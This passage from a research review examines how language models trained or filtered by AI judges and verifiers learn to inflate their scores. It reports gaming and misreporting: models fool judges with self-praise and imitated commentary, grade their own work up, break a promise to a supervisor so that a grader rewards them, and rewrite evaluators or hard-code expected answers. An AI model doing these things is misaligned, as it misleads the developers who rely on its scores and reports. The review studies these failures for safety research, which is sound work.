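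Using the panel as the training reward led to a similar result in practice. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which wasn't used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The prediction depends on judges agreeing about what looks plausible, and Wang found that they agree only in part. On a scale where 0 means that a Llama judge accepted no more errors than at the start and 1 means that it accepted all of them, errors learned against the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18. Those learned against the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. A second judge from another family may therefore be more useful than Zhou's results suggest, especially if the first one is weak, but it does not replace knowing the correct answer.

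### Choosing among finished programs

A model can persuade a judge without being trained against it. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judge them. Hidden unit tests determined which programs worked. Zhou then examined what happens when a developer draws k of the 16 programs and keeps one that the judge rated highest.

The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points with a single candidate and by 59 points with 16. With 16, the judge nearly always found a program to accept, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

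This judge can choose poorly among 16 programs for the same problem even though, in a separate check, it accepted right programs 44 points more often than wrong ones. A judge can produce such a gap by accepting programs for easy problems and rejecting those for hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two programs for the same problem. And if all 16 are wrong, there is no right program to choose.

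With 16 candidates, a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 38 points. In some cases, the wording of the judge's instructions mattered more than the judge's size. On the same 1,920 programs, a Llama judge understated quality by 11 points under a strict instruction and overstated it by 72 under a lenient one. In a smaller test on 30 competition mathematics problems, a model judging its own answers produced a gap of 35 points with 16 candidates, although nearly a third of its outputs contained no readable final answer.

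### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou tried the obvious remedy of telling it to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict. The judge could already see the candidate answer and was also told to reject it when uncertain.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and the candidate passed only if the two matched. This worked even though the judge could still see the candidate. The comparison used only 128 answers, so 1.2% is about one accepted error. But a stricter version, in which the judge never saw the candidate, gave the same result on the full test set, accepting 1.0% to 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

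The reason is straightforward. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy.

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so if its answers were independent of the candidate answers, it could have accepted at most 7% of the errors. It accepted 72%, so the candidate answers must have influenced it even though it was told to work out the answer. Zhou also gives a lower bound on this influence. If Δ is the amount by which the false-positive rate exceeds the ceiling (here 7%), the judge's answer must carry at least 2Δ² nats of information about the candidate (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Here Δ is 0.65, which gives 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits.

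When used as the training reward, the independent verdict accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs, while the share of wrong answers the ordinary judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed roughly flat under both, so the independent verdict kept wrong answers from inflating the score but didn't make the model better.

It also depends on a judge that can do the task. In the programming test with 16 candidates, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge but widened it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

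*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same dependence with much stronger models. In each of 12 rounds, a model wrote eight Python functions, and the best two became the starting point for the next round. Half of a function's score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the functions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a set of hidden tests.

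One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With ordinary judging, 90 of 96 functions in one run and 93 of 96 in another were wrong but scored well. The winning function also joined intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the line that did this and praised it as correct. When the judge committed to its own solution first, the number of wrong functions that scored well fell to zero in both runs.

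On a second task, interpreting written durations, the remedy backfired. The count rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's own solution accepted some malformed input. By the end of one of these runs, the functions passed exactly the same share of the hidden tests as the judge's solution, and the evaluator scored them 0.99.

A developer can check for this in advance by having the judge attempt the task and running hidden tests on the result. Gozel ran this check three times per task. Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task, which is consistent with the failure on that task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task every time and was rarely fooled on it even with ordinary judging (4 of 96), so the model that was stronger overall was not the safer judge. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once in three attempts. The remedy worked there because the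 judge happened to commit to a correct solution, and another attempt might have failed. The other two tasks were too easy to produce any gap, so the evidence comes from two problems.

Few developers seem to use this remedy. Gozel examined 24 relevant default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation packages and found none that made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate's answer in view, the method that failed for Zhou.

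A judge that must first commit to its own answer loses much of what made self-judging attractive, because the first view relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. In Zhou's experiment the judge could still correct the model, because the same network was right 93% of the time as a solver and 20% of the time as the model under training. Normally the two rates would be much closer, and the filter would mostly keep answers the model tends to give anyway, including its usual mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Zhou's guarantee for the training reward assumes that the errors of the judge and the model are largely independent, which is hardest to satisfy when they are the same model. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so in its present form it can't be used for essays or research proposals.

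### When the model can reason normally

The gap between 20% and 93% points to the most important limit on Zhou's headline result. In the main experiments, the model had its reasoning mode switched off and had to return a short structured answer, which held its accuracy far below what it could achieve. When the model could reason normally, its score overstated its accuracy by only about 10 points. A developer training a competent model on school mathematics should therefore not expect a gap of 74 points.

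But the gap may be small more because the task was easy than because the judge was reliable, since a model that gets most problems right leaves few errors to accept. In the programming test, the model did reason normally, yet the gap still reached 59 points, and fewer than a third of the programs were correct. The danger seems to lie in tasks that are hard for the model, which are also the tasks on which developers most want it to improve.

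Even with reasoning suppressed, inflation did not always occur. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, and there was no sign that the judge accepted more errors. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a single run without inflation is weak evidence that the procedure is safe.

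*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable model, harder mathematics and normal reasoning. It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker, fixed judge. Accuracy first rose, as the first view would predict, then fell while the reward kept rising. By then the model was adding text that imitated the judge's own commentary to its solutions, and the judge's evaluations had become short and superficial.

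This is probably the best illustration of how the two views fit together. The model learned some mathematics from the judge's reward before it learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues could see where accuracy peaked because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers would have no obvious reason to stop training at that point.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against reasoning judges on open-ended tasks, where no exact answer exists, learned to produce misleading outputs that also persuaded other, stronger judges.

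### Essays, self-set rewards and attention to the grader

Before Zhou's work, researchers had already seen judges' scores diverge from people's. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each. The same model judged each version, giving feedback and a score out of ten. Its scores rose well above those of human raters, who were mostly humanities graduates or teachers working from the same criteria. The raters saw little improvement after the first revision except in grammar and punctuation, and they rated the last versions lower. With GPT-4 the problem was milder, and human scores were still rising towards the end.

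No training took place, so the inflation came entirely from the exchange of drafts and feedback. It also depended on what the judge could see. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. This problem is milder than Zhou's, where judges with no shared history also accepted the errors. For essays revised in conversation, using a fresh judge each time may be enough to fix it.

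A model that sets its own reward doesn't need to persuade anyone. It can wirehead, which means controlling the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is for. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions. In the first, the model did a task and then graded its own work, and the grade was its reward. In the second, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, the model received the outside reward and didn't grade itself.

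If honest work earns at most r < 1 and the model can always write a grade of 1, writing 1 earns at least 1 − r more on every attempt. When Llama's own grade set its reward on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality fell to about 0.05. Quality was 0.20 under the outside reward. Grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for judging whether film reviews were positive. On simple arithmetic, Mistral got 75% right and still inflated its grades.

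Even when the grade had no effect on the reward, models overrated their summaries by about 0.55. Some of that gap may come from the measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary, because a good summary can share few of them. The difference between the conditions is more reliable, since they differed only in whether the grade affected the reward.

In this experiment, training reinforced the grade as part of the output, so the model could learn to write high grades directly. In the loops of Zhou and of Yuan and colleagues, training reinforces only the answer, so the model has to get a high grade through the answer itself. This makes the self-grading result an extreme case. In a forum post about the self-grading paper, the researchers say they don't consider the problem a huge concern at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. The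 researchers expect more trouble if models come to train continuously without supervision.

A model might also learn to work out what a grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning to satisfy one judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of the model from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies on invented documents such as articles and memos. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. If the model's behaviour matched what the grader supposedly rewarded in both cases, the grader was influencing it.

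In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Tests of harmless coding-style preferences showed the same trend on average across 14 sets of tasks. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets.

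Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions were better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the change. Their experiment doesn't measure whether the model's work got worse, so it isn't evidence of a score gap. It does suggest that the habit of serving the grader can grow during training while the scores look normal, because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developer wants, as long as the grader and developer agree. The researchers suspect that the main cause is reinforcement learning on outcomes in general, so replacing a language-model judge with a program that checks results might not remove the habit.

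## The view that evidence from outside the loop decides the matter

Most of the disagreement so far concerns filters that have no access to the right answer. In their survey, Chen and colleagues take a third view, that this lack of access matters more than anything else about the filter. On this view, a developer can trust a filter score to the extent that it depends on information the model did not supply and cannot influence. An answer key meets both conditions. A second copy of the model fails the first, and a test file the model can edit fails the second. A judge that commits to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer falls in between, because it adds no new facts but the candidate answer influences it less.

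### From a closed loop to new facts

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, start the argument with a loop that has no filter at all. If a model with output distribution Q trains a successor R on its own outputs, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

Training can't change H(Q), the entropy of the outputs, and the KL divergence is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With limited data, the successor is usually a little worse because rare outputs drop out by chance.

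Adding a filter moves the model away from a copy. But if the filter consults only the model, the direction of movement also comes from the model, as in the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe. Zenil and colleagues state the limit with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let M be some fact about the world, D and B the data and background knowledge available to the loop, and Y anything the loop computes from them. Then

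I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of self-grading can reveal more about M than the loop's inputs did.

Zenil and colleagues point out that this limit caps the information available to a model but doesn't determine how much of it the model can use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but finding them still takes computation. A closed loop can therefore make a model better, as the first view holds, though the loop's own score can't show whether it has.

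An outside check adds information about each output that doesn't come from the model. Running a program the model wrote shows whether it crashes, whatever the model predicted. The outputs can still all come from the model. For example, a chess program can learn entirely from games against itself, because the rules determine who won.

In a small experiment, Zenil and colleagues had a search program (not a language model) work out which rule had produced a sequence of zeros and ones. It started with eight digits and added one to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. Its accuracy on further digits stayed at 54%, close to chance, when it supplied the new digits from its own best guess at the rule, but reached 99% when the true rule supplied them. True digits were bound to help, but in both cases the program's best guess fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so a perfect fit did not show that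 it had learned the rule.

Outside information can become very sparse and still remove a model's error. Suppose a fraction α of each generation's training data comes from the true distribution and the rest from the model, so that each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − α. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks towards zero even though α does too. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains. In this idealised case, the error disappears only if the fractions add up without limit. For real systems, Chen and colleagues note that nobody has worked out the minimum rate of outside information that keeps a loop improving.

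### Retraining through an imperfect verifier

Outside checks also make mistakes. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how many a loop can tolerate. Their main theorem covers a simple case with these assumptions:

- The data fall into two equally common classes, each scattered around its own centre in a space with many dimensions.
- A model labels the data and gets a fraction p of the labels wrong.
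- A filter keeps right labels with probability φ (its true-positive rate) and wrong ones with probability ψ (its false-positive rate). It decides on each example independently.
- A new linear classifier trains only on the labels that the filter kept, and their number grows without limit.

The result depends on a breakdown point,

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier agrees with the best possible one on 100% of cases if p is below p*, and on 0% if p is above p*, because it has then learned to swap the two classes. The condition p < p* is equivalent to (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that more right labels than wrong ones pass the filter.

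The filter from the earlier example that passed 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 60%, so it would be good enough for a model that is wrong 40% of the time. The original filter, which passed only 30% of wrong answers, has a breakdown point of 75%, which is still too low for a model that is wrong 95% of the time.

Reinforcement learning has a more lenient condition. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model learns whenever the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate and gets worse whenever it falls below, while the size of the difference mainly affects how fast this happens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, cancels the false-positive rate and leaves a signal proportional to the difference between the two rates. Both this condition and the stricter one assume fixed error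 rates. Zhou's judge met the lenient condition at first, but training pushed its two rates together.

Feng and colleagues tested their condition on a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that computed the eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) of 5-by-5 matrices. Its answers were correct to within 1% for 20% of the matrices. Its top 50 candidate answers included a correct one 60% of the time, but its most probable candidate was correct only 19% of the time, so sharpening would not have helped this model.

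They then trained new models on up to 10 million of the original model's answers. Without a filter, the new models did worse than the original. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. When the filter was made noisy on purpose, the new model overtook the original at a p* of about 0.65, where the filter let through just over half of the wrong answers. Taken literally, the theorem would have required a p* of 0.80, since the original model was wrong 80% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that a set of eigenvalues can be wrong in many ways, so the errors don't reinforce one another as they do when there are only two classes. Overtaking the original is also easier than reaching perfect accuracy.

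Their test on news summaries is harder to explain on this view. Meta's Llama 2 wrote the summaries, and its successor Llama 3, which summarises better, selected some for training. Training on that selection worked about as well as training on a random one. When Llama 2 selected from its own summaries, the trained model improved on the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that new information entered through the articles, many of which Llama 2 had not trained on. But Llama 3 selected from summaries of the same articles, so being a different and better model did not make it a better filter. A filter has to be accurate on the particular outputs it judges as well as independent of the model that wrote them.

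Feng and colleagues' theorem covers one round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked where many rounds lead when the verifier is biased. In their setting, the truth is a linear relation y = x·θ* + noise, and the model has to estimate θ*. The verifier has its own estimate θ_c, which it never reveals, and accepts a data point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

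In Yi and colleagues' setup, the model first fits some real data. It then repeatedly generates data, discards what the verifier rejects and refits itself on the rest. The verifier's bias, Δ, is the distance between the true parameter, θ*, and the verifier's estimate of it, θ_c. Yi and colleagues assume that this distance is at most r, which also sets how lenient the verifier is. Another term, σ_c, allows for noise.

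A single round reduces the model's random error but introduces some of the verifier's bias, so it helps when the reduction is larger than the bias. For repeated rounds, they prove a bound for a scheme that arranges the inputs along d fixed perpendicular directions. With n_j accepted samples per direction at step j, noise variance σ² and some constant ρ below 1, the estimate θ_k after k rounds satisfies

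E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, both terms vanish, and the model ends up at θ_c instead of θ*. The error that remains is Δ². Repeated retraining therefore leaves the model better than it started only if Δ² is smaller than its initial error. A stricter verifier gets it to θ_c faster but doesn't change the destination.

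In this setting, the pass rate is highest when the model has learned all of the verifier's errors, even though the verifier is entirely independent of the model. If the verifier's bias is small, true quality can rise for several rounds and then level off or fall.

Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in a generator of handwritten digits that began with 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtering, it scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. The same kind of generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The best filter had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections carried information from them. Filters trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or to worse images.

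### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how little outside information is enough. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, rewarding each solution by the same model's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with known answers.

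When training continued far past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

They then showed the judge the correct answer on some of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of prompts and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

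Such a small share can work because only the judge saw the answers, so the model couldn't tell which solutions would be checked against one. The form of the reward may also have helped. A log-probability has no lower limit, and Rentschler and Roberts didn't rescale the rewards within each group, so one confident "No" could outweigh many small gains from persuasion. They did not test either explanation. The 1% result also comes from an easy task, and given the slight decline, a longer run might have collapsed.

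Other experiments suggest that a few labels are not always enough. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained small models on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems. Reward hacking sometimes persisted on the unlabelled problems even though the labelled ones gave sound signals. Having no outside answers is usually worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked only for models specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

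Outside information can also help without including any answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and learn to predict their output. A gate ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it finished without an error and gave the same output both times. Even when the reward was just agreement among the model's own 16 predictions, accuracy rose from 14% to 67%. Accuracy reached 71% when the reward was for predictions that matched the true output.

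Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including the one based on true outputs. The pool had filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even the answer key was unreliable. Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling the data matters more than controlling the reward. But the reward did matter in their second task, which used a simple language in which every program has exactly one output. Without a gate, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 53% when the reward was based on true outputs and fell to 38% or 18% when it was based on agreement.

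Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice. When the gate admitted 5% of the programs it should have rejected, agreement exceeded accuracy by 44 points during training, up from 16, but accuracy on separate test problems held up until the leak was much larger.

### Selection by the environment

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) used a physical consequence instead of a grader to select training data. They placed copies of Qwen 2.5 7B in simulated networks of Linux machines and instructed them to free up storage space. If a run gained space, every exchange in it became training data, and nobody graded the code or the reasoning. The researchers argue that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy.

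They trained three lineages through 13 versions each. Separate test runs measured how much space each version took over per run:

| Training data | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier data | 5.2 GB | 26.1 GB | 25.6 GB |
| The three latest data sets | 5.7 GB | 18.8 GB | 14.9 GB |
| The three best-performing data sets | 7.3 GB | 19.1 GB | 9.5 GB |

All three lineages learned from the environment, but the last one lost most of its gains after the eleventh version. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the loss to combining successful strategies from different periods that didn't fit together. Because each method had only one lineage, chance could also explain it.

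Persuasion had no effect on the environment, but the selection still had side effects. Two lineages eventually stopped writing code that worked on the first attempt. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate way to get extra debugging turns for exploration. A simpler explanation is that a run with failed attempts and corrections produced more exchanges than a clean run, and so contributed more training examples. Training would then favour failing first even if failing did nothing to free space.

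The filter also ignored everything except storage space, which it measured accurately. Some runs ended because the model had damaged the simulated machines too badly to continue. The filter's scores did not track general programming ability either. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the final versions scored 74–76%, compared with 78% for the original model.

### Two production systems

Large developers mostly combine outside checks with judges. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with an answer key. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores, then used it to reward the model writing the proofs.

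The verifier's reward also had a loophole, because the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to check whether the reported flaws existed. When the meta-verifier's verdict was included in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed just as accurate.

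The meta-verifier both set the reward and measured the improvement, so the rise to 0.96 is a rise in a filter score. Mathematicians' marks for the finished proofs are better evidence. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Human labels were needed to build the filter and test the result, but the loop could run for at least two rounds without new ones.

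*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a computer system, such as a terminal or a website, will return after an AI agent acts on it. A judge scored the predictions on qualities including factual accuracy and consistency. The model learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions and to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

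To remedy this, the Qwen team mixed the judge's scores with those of rule-based programs in a ratio of nine to one, told the judge to require exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable, and removed everything except the prediction before the judge saw it. They report that training was stable with this design. Since they used the three remedies together, it is unclear how much the rule-based scores contributed.

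In another experiment, the judge saw the system's real output and chose which of two predictions was closer to it. Training was slow, partly because the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible. Access to the right information doesn't help much if the judge can't use it reliably.

### What outside checks miss

Unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of this limitation by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming problems, one with the original tests (about three per problem) and the other with about a hundred different tests per problem.

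The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, however, the two models differed by only 0.20 points, and a difference above 0.75 points was unlikely according to the analysis. About 48% of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, but the rate of wrong passes did not rise from its initial level, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs.

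The score in Zhang's experiment was too high, but there was little proxy drift, which is quite different from what happened with Zhou's judge. A gap in a test suite lets through particular wrong programs for one problem, whereas a persuasive style can fool a judge on every problem. Zhang limits the finding to small models and 400 training steps. More capable models can find general tricks for tests too, and Zhang cites experiments in which models rewrote the evaluator or hard-coded the expected answers.

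Even an exact check may measure something narrower than the developer wants. A filter that uses an answer key, as in STaR, keeps right answers reached through flawed steps. *Checking the Checkers* counts these answers as false positives if the goal is valid reasoning.

An accurate score also doesn't guarantee new abilities. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used an exact interpreter for a small programming language as its filter. The trained model improved, but the original model overtook it when both were given enough attempts per problem. Training had therefore mostly brought out solutions the original model could already find, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

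Closed loops can still help. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), self-trained models with 12 billion or more parameters came closer to the results of training with correct answers, while small ones often changed right answers into wrong ones. A 4-billion-parameter model got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters through self-training, but it could not work up to puzzles with six to eight characters without known answers. Models seem to need outside evidence more as tasks get harder for them.

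### Essays, advice and research

For open-ended work, a developer can usually check some parts exactly and the rest only by judgement. A program can confirm that the quotations in an essay match their sources, but not that the argument is worth reading. Rentschler and Roberts combined the two kinds of check on questions about a given passage. They checked the answer exactly and had a judge decide whether the passage supported it. On a separate test of whether the model kept to a passage that contradicts common knowledge, accuracy rose to 70%, compared with 62% for the exact check alone. But the exact check did not fully protect the accuracy it measured. On the kinds of questions used in training, average accuracy fell from 62% to 57%, and on one data set it fell by half.

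Where there is no exact check, the main outside source is human judgement. If Yi and colleagues' result carries over, repeated training against human ratings leads to whatever the raters prefer, including any biases they share. They caution that it may not carry over neatly, because language may have no single "true model" to converge on. Ratings of advice may also reflect the person's immediate satisfaction, which the model can influence directly, because whether the advice was good may become clear only months later.

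Chen and colleagues count research taste and creative quality among the things nobody can yet verify. Experiments do provide outside evidence in research, but Zenil and colleagues observe that someone investigating an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure and which tests would separate the competing explanations. A model that makes those decisions gains influence over its own filter, even if it can't influence the measurements.

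For all three kinds of work, a developer who combines exact checks with a judge would do well to track the two scores separately, because in a nine-to-one mixture like Qwen-AgentWorld's, the total can rise while the exact-check score falls.

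## How much selection a fixed filter can bear

Even if the filter stays the same throughout training, the developer has to decide how hard to select: how many candidates to choose from for each place in the training data, where to set the threshold, or how far reinforcement learning may move the model from its starting point. A little selection helps whenever good outputs tend to score higher than bad ones. But in Zhou's programming test, choosing among 16 candidates raised the pass rate a great deal and quality hardly at all. How much selection is too much depends mostly on the filter's errors, especially among the highest-scoring outputs.

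### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four can occur in filtering:

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Among many essays of equal merit, the one with the top grade is the one the judge overrated most.
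- Extremal: selection pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. A reward model trained on answers of up to a page may have learned that detail is good, and go on rewarding it in answers of twenty pages.
- Causal: the developer acts on something that went along with quality but didn't produce it. Careful programmers tend to write both correct code and helpful comments, so a judge may come to favour comments. Training a model to add them doesn't fix its bugs.
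- Adversarial: another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. A model that has learned to pursue reward for its own sake might edit the tests it is supposed to pass.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects require an intervention in the system. Filtering a batch of finished outputs only selects among them, while training on them is an intervention because it changes the model that generates the next batch. Self-training is therefore exposed to all four effects.

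### Picking the best of 16

In the simplest case, score = quality + error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best-scoring of 16 outputs raises the score by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

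Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove how much of such a score is real. With both averages at zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The variances are equal here, so half of the gain is real and quality rises by about 1.25.

| Candidates | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with an error-free filter |
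|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score always improves by twice as much as quality does, so the gap between them widens as selection gets stronger, but quality never falls. If all filter errors were like this, the only argument against more selection would be the computation it requires. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much computation and raises quality by one standard deviation.

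*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a noisy score. Halving every score in the example would correct the estimate of progress but leave the ranking unchanged, so the filter would choose the same outputs. Discounting improves the choice only if the developer knows that some kinds of output get noisier scores than others.

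Extra candidates stop helping much sooner with a pass-or-fail filter, because it can't rank the outputs that pass. The original filter in the earlier example passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question, and the developer keeps one answer per question, choosing one that passes if possible. Then 74% of the kept answers are right with two candidates per question, and 81% with four. More candidates can't raise this above 82%, the share of passing answers that are right. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the limit is 14%, and extra candidates mainly make it more likely that something passes.

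### Rare errors that are very large

When quality and error are both normal, the likeliest way for an output to score 10 is to have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because extreme values of either are so rare. With a heavy-tailed error, the likeliest way is an ordinary output with an error of about 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

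e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs that pass falls back to the unfiltered average. If the error is still independent but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a related result. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring outputs.

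Much less extreme errors can have the same effect in practice. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, and these outputs are of average quality. Among the rest, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between score and quality across all outputs is then 0.86, which would make this an excellent filter by most standards.

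| Candidates | Chance that an output with the phrase wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, the winners that contain the phrase score about 10 and have a quality of 0, while the rest score about 3.6 and have a quality of about 2.9. Score and quality are therefore strongly negatively correlated among the winners. A developer who checked the filter on 200 ordinary outputs before training would have had an 82% chance of never seeing the phrase. A filter can thus agree closely with quality before training and poorly afterwards, even though the filter has not changed.

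Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence to try to keep the model close to outputs the filter scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues show that this can also fail when the filter's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A model that produced such an output once in every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by at least 1. Its KL divergence from the original would be about 0.013 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for picking the best of 16. If it instead produced errors above a million once in a million attempts, its average score would still rise by at least 1, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Average quality would barely change in either case, because almost all of the model's outputs would be the same as before.

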